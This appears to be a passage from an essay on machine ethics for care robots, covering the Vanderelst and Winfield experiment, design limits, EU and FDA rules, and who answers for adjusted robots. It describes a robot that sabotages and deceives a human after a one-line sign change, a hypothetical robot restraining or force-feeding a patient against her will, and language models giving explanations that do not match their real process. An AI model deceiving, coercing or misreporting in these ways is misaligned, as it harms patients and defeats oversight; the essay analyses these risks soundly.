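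Few recent writers take a firm side on whether to build moral machines. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Reiter, Norman and colleagues reviewed ten papers from 2017 to 2024. One openly advocated moral machines, two clearly opposed them, and seven weighed the benefits and dangers without taking a side. A single reviewer selected the papers by following citations, so the count is only a rough guide to opinion.

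### An ethical robot with one line changed

Alan Winfield has built explicit ethical agents in the laboratory but doubts that anyone should use them in the real world. One reason is an experiment with two Nao robots, described in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016). One robot stood in for a human and walked towards one of two buttons on the floor without knowing which was correct. The other robot, its assistant, knew the answer. About once a second, the assistant predicted where both robots would end up if it did nothing, walked to either button, or pointed to either button, and it scored each result.

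The score for a robot that finishes *d* metres from the wrong button is

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

which is about 0.08 at the wrong button and almost 1 a metre away from it. The assistant chose the act with the highest total, and the total depended on one line of code:

| Version of the assistant | What it maximises | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical | *q* for the human | Pointed out the correct button if the human was heading for the wrong one |
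| Competitive | *q* for itself | Went to the correct button itself, whatever the human did |
| Aggressive | −*q* for the human | Pointed to the wrong button if the human was heading for the correct one |

A single minus sign was enough to turn a robot that helped a human into an aggressive one that sabotaged them, because both robots needed the same predictions about the human. In the collection by Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield describes the few lines of code involved as a single point of vulnerability. He thinks ethical robots are unusually dangerous if somebody hacks them.

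The danger is real, but removing a robot's ethics wouldn't remove it. A simple tablet dispenser has no moral principles, yet someone who altered its dose table could kill its owner. The experiment shows that a robot that understands what people want can be turned into a good deceiver, though the setup made deception easy because the stand-in for the human always went where the assistant pointed. The result applies equally to designs that learn a user's values. A profile recording that a widow values company above everything else helps a robot care for her, but it would also help a dishonest owner of the software sell her things.

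Vanderelst and Winfield consider making each robot check its ethical rules against a secure server and shut down if the check fails. They doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, so they call for legislation. Shutting down a care robot may also be harmful. A thief who wanted to silence the alarm in Louis's house would only need to corrupt the rules enough to fail the check.

### Fixing the context instead of the ethics

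Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would restrict the settings in which robots work, so that the robots don't need ethics to deal with the unexpected. Their example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its designers may not know which move it will make next, but this creates no moral problem because it can only play Go. Erica Neely doubts that the same approach would work for machines that face a wide range of situations. A care robot falls between AlphaGo and those machines. It has fewer tasks than a human carer, but its actions, unlike moves in Go, can hurt someone.

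A designer can still limit which acts the robot can perform, whom it serves, which rooms it enters, and how long it works before someone checks on it. The limit on acts would have helped Marsha most. Without restraints or access to sedatives, Casey could not have used either, regardless of its principles or how wrong its information was. Restraint, sedation and forced feeding are good candidates for a hard-coded ban because mistakes about them are grave, and there is usually time to fetch a person before anyone needs to consider them. A ban also doesn't depend on the robot judging the patient's state of mind correctly.

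A robot is also poorly suited to deciding that a patient is not competent to refuse. Even MedEthEx relied on a human to judge the patient's reasons. If a robot made this judgment itself, misreading a patient's face or speech would take away her right to refuse everything else. Casey's outdated belief about Marsha's delirium had this effect.

But limiting a machine's context doesn't remove the moral choices from its design. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue against moral machines with the example of a couple who have been drinking at home when the man becomes violent. The woman runs to her car, but a built-in breathalyser detects alcohol and the engine won't start. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask how anyone should program such a device. Yet the simplest version of it is the kind of machine they recommend, with one task, one safety rule and no moral reasoning. Its designer has already decided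 that preventing drunk driving matters more than any reason for driving away. Poulsen would still keep the device simple, because a breathalyser programmed to weigh up emergencies could let a drunk driver kill somebody. That may be the right choice, but it is still a moral choice that the designer makes in advance.

Referring hard cases to people also has drawbacks. Fossa points out that a robot that froze whenever it met a moral question would hardly be autonomous, and few people would want one. Suppose a robot on a ward gives 200 prompts a day and refers one in 20 to a nurse. She would be interrupted ten times a day and, if busy, might start to approve whatever the robot suggests. If the robot refers only one in 200, she is interrupted once a day, but the robot has to be much better at recognising which cases are hard.

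A person can also be in charge in name only. Jecker describes Matt, who has chronic back pain and would normally go to a surgeon, but his clinic's new AI system recommends physiotherapy. His doctor says she doesn't understand why, but advises him to follow the recommendation because a study has validated the system. Jecker defends this advice, arguing that people trust human experts whose brains they can't inspect, so they can also trust a machine that has proved reliable. Her argument works for back pain because researchers can find out whether patients recovered. No such study could show that Marsha ought to have stayed in bed, so a nurse who approved Casey's proposal because of its record would not have a comparable reason.

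While the robot waits for a person, a sensible default is to choose whichever act is easier to undo. It should stop feeding Fossa's patient and call someone, because she can eat an hour later if she does want food, but nobody can undo an hour of feeding her against her will. The same reasoning favours acting after a fall, because a long wait on the floor may do lasting damage. A designer could hard-code such a default for each task without knowing anything about the person's values, and let people change it where the stakes are low.

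### Which part of a task to give a robot

Some tasks divide into a part that a robot can do and a part that a person should keep. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe propose finding the division with what they call the nature-of-activities approach. It distinguishes goal-directed activities, which people do mainly for a result outside the activity, from practice-oriented ones, where much of the point is in doing them. Driving to work is usually goal-directed, because most people would lose nothing that mattered to them if they got there another way. Reading a novel is practice-oriented, because someone who reads a summary can learn how the story ends without getting what a reader of the novel gets.

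Most care has both goal-directed and practice-oriented aspects. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe consider a nurse who collects urine from children having chemotherapy for a laboratory to test for toxic traces of the drugs. The visit as a whole is practice-oriented, because the nurse sees how the child is and remains responsible for the child's care. Taking the sample from the toilet is goal-directed, and it is dangerous because the toxins can pass through the skin and nurses often have no time to put on protective clothing.

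They therefore describe a robot, the "wee-bot", that does only the dangerous part. It drives to the child's room and waits until the nurse confirms that she is there. It then collects the sample from the toilet or a waste container in the bathroom and returns to her. She decides whether to send the sample to the laboratory or have the robot analyse it and send the results to the cancer specialist. The robot can't finish the job without her, so the design keeps her in touch with the child and responsible for the test. This hard-codes an ethical decision as a sequence of steps, and the robot doesn't need to represent responsibility as a value.

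Whether a machine should lift someone depends on what being lifted means to that person. It may be only a way of getting from the bed to the wheelchair, in which case a machine that does it safely is better than waiting for a carer, or it may be a moment of human contact on which trust depends. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe regard both views as legitimate, so they would leave the choice to the person being lifted, at least at home. They accept stricter limits in nursing homes, where staff and other residents have claims too. They also warn that if institutions save money by using robots, someone who wants a human carer may find that none is available.

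This approach explains a mistake in Casey's design that the language of principles misses. Casey's designers in effect described using the toilet as a purely goal-directed activity, with the goal of keeping Marsha clean and dry. A diaper achieves that goal as well as a toilet does, but Marsha wanted to use the toilet herself, as adults ordinarily do. If a designer builds in the wrong description of a task, even a robot with a good list of values may not detect that any of them is at stake.

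The approach gives less guidance on who should describe the activity when people disagree. A daughter may think her father's weekly shave is a chance for conversation, while he only wants to be rid of his beard. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe would presumably side with him, because it is his face. But for the urine sample they rely on their own analysis of what matters in the nurse's visit, and a child who dreads those visits might disagree with it.

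### What law and standards require in advance

Regulators already make manufacturers decide many things before a robot is used. They mostly require limits on what the robot may do or how much it may change, and leave the choice of values open.

The international standard ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots that aren't medical devices: mobile servants, robots that physically assist people, and robots that carry them. Before selling a robot, a manufacturer who follows the standard identifies the hazards, including wrong decisions by the robot, and reduces them first through the design, then with protective measures, and finally with instructions for users. However, this is a safety standard, and a robot could presumably meet it and still go on feeding Fossa's patient.

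Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, the manufacturer of a machine that learns must assess how its behaviour may develop after sale and keep that behaviour within a defined task and space. Neither the machine's learning nor an operator's settings may alter its safety functions in a way that could create a hazard, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. These rules require many robots to have a fixed safety core of the kind that Poulsen and Burmeister propose, but still allow a resident to decide whether the robot knocks.

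The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in a product that already needs approval from an outside body, such as many medical devices. The provider must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. If the system will keep learning, the provider can specify the expected changes at the first assessment, and changes within that specification don't require a new assessment. The Act set 2 August 2027 as the date these duties begin for such products, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as 2 August 2028.

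One provision of the AI Act fixes a value for everybody. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age or disability to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A companion robot that exploited a widow's loneliness to make her spend her savings would probably break this rule, no matter how much she valued its company.

The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The agency's guidance for AI-enabled devices, first finalised in December 2024, allows for changes that differ between sites or patients.

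Suppose a medication robot counts as a medical device, and its plan lets it learn to wait between 10 and 60 minutes before repeating a reminder. It could wait 15 minutes for one patient and 50 for another, but if it learned that a third did best with 90, it would have to stop at 60 until the manufacturer obtained permission for more. The regulator has fixed the range and the method of adjustment, and the patient's behaviour determines the setting. Nobody at the agency has to decide how much autonomy matters to each patient, though whoever chose the 60-minute limit has judged how much delay is acceptable.

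### Who answers for a robot that its user has adjusted

Once a patient has changed a robot's settings, it is less clear whom to blame for what the robot does. In *Should Care Robots Answer?*, the ethicist Mario Kropf (2026) starts with the more modest question of whom people may ask for an explanation. Kropf distinguishes answerability from accountability. An agent is answerable if others can reasonably demand its reasons for an act, and accountable if they can also praise or blame it in the full moral sense.

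Kropf imagines a robot that leads a group discussion in a nursing home and reveals personal stories about Tom, a resident. This harms Tom's interests as much as if another resident had told the stories. Kropf therefore thinks Tom may ask the robot why it told them, even though it didn't intend to embarrass him. The programmed priorities and learned patterns that guided the robot's choice can serve as its reasons for this purpose. But a good explanation must also be sincere, and a robot can be sincere only in the limited sense that its account reliably reflects how it reached the decision. It can say "I'm sorry", but it isn't accountable, because it feels no remorse and sanctions mean nothing to it.

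Even thin sincerity is hard to achieve, because a language model can produce a convincing explanation that doesn't match the process behind the robot's action, and Tom would have no way of knowing. A record of the settings and rules that the robot used would be a better basis for its answer. Winfield also wants robots to answer questions about the future, such as "what would you do if I fell down?" This would be especially useful to someone who has just adjusted a robot, because she could find out before she needs help that her new setting also stops the robot from calling for it.

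Suppose Louis has ranked privacy above health, so the robot doesn't call anyone when he falls, and he lies on the floor for hours. When his daughter-in-law asks why, the robot answers, "He ranked privacy first." This may be true, but it doesn't settle who is accountable. In a conference abstract, Kropf names control, knowledge and intention as conditions for moral responsibility. Who meets these conditions depends on how the ranking came about.

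| How privacy came to outrank health | Who should answer for the result |
| --- | --- |
| Louis knew that the robot would not call after a fall, and accepted the risk | Louis for his choice, and the manufacturer for offering it |
| The setup questions never mentioned falls | The manufacturer |
| A relative told the robot that he wanted to be left alone, which was untrue | The relative, and the manufacturer if the robot never checked with Louis |
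| The robot inferred it from two bad-tempered evenings | The manufacturer, which decided how fast the robot should learn |
| Louis chose it years ago and has since developed dementia | Whoever had agreed to review his settings |

The manufacturer appears in most rows because it controls which settings exist and how the robot acts on them, even if it knows nothing about Louis. Louis is fully responsible only in the first row, and only for a choice that mainly affects him. If the robot had left another resident on the floor because Louis ranked company first and wanted it to stay with him, his preference would not excuse the manufacturer or the nursing home.

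*Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare* assigns responsibility to caregivers, designers and institutions. That list is sensible for robots that staff control, but it omits the user, who becomes a kind of co-designer in hybrid designs. When more people are involved, each can shift the blame to another. Wagner (2026) warns in *Why care resists coding* that sharing care between humans and AI, and trying to build ethics into the design, can spread accountability so thinly that nobody clearly answers to the patient. He thinks governance rules and the way clinical work is organised have to prevent this.

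Reiter and colleagues criticise the AI Act for lacking clear guidelines on liability for the decisions such machines make. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive partly fills this gap for products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they assess whether it is defective. A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability just by showing that the robot learned its dangerous behaviour in the customer's home. But the directive covers only losses such as injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damaged property. If Casey had held Marsha down for an hour without injuring her physically or psychologically, she would have to seek a remedy under other laws.
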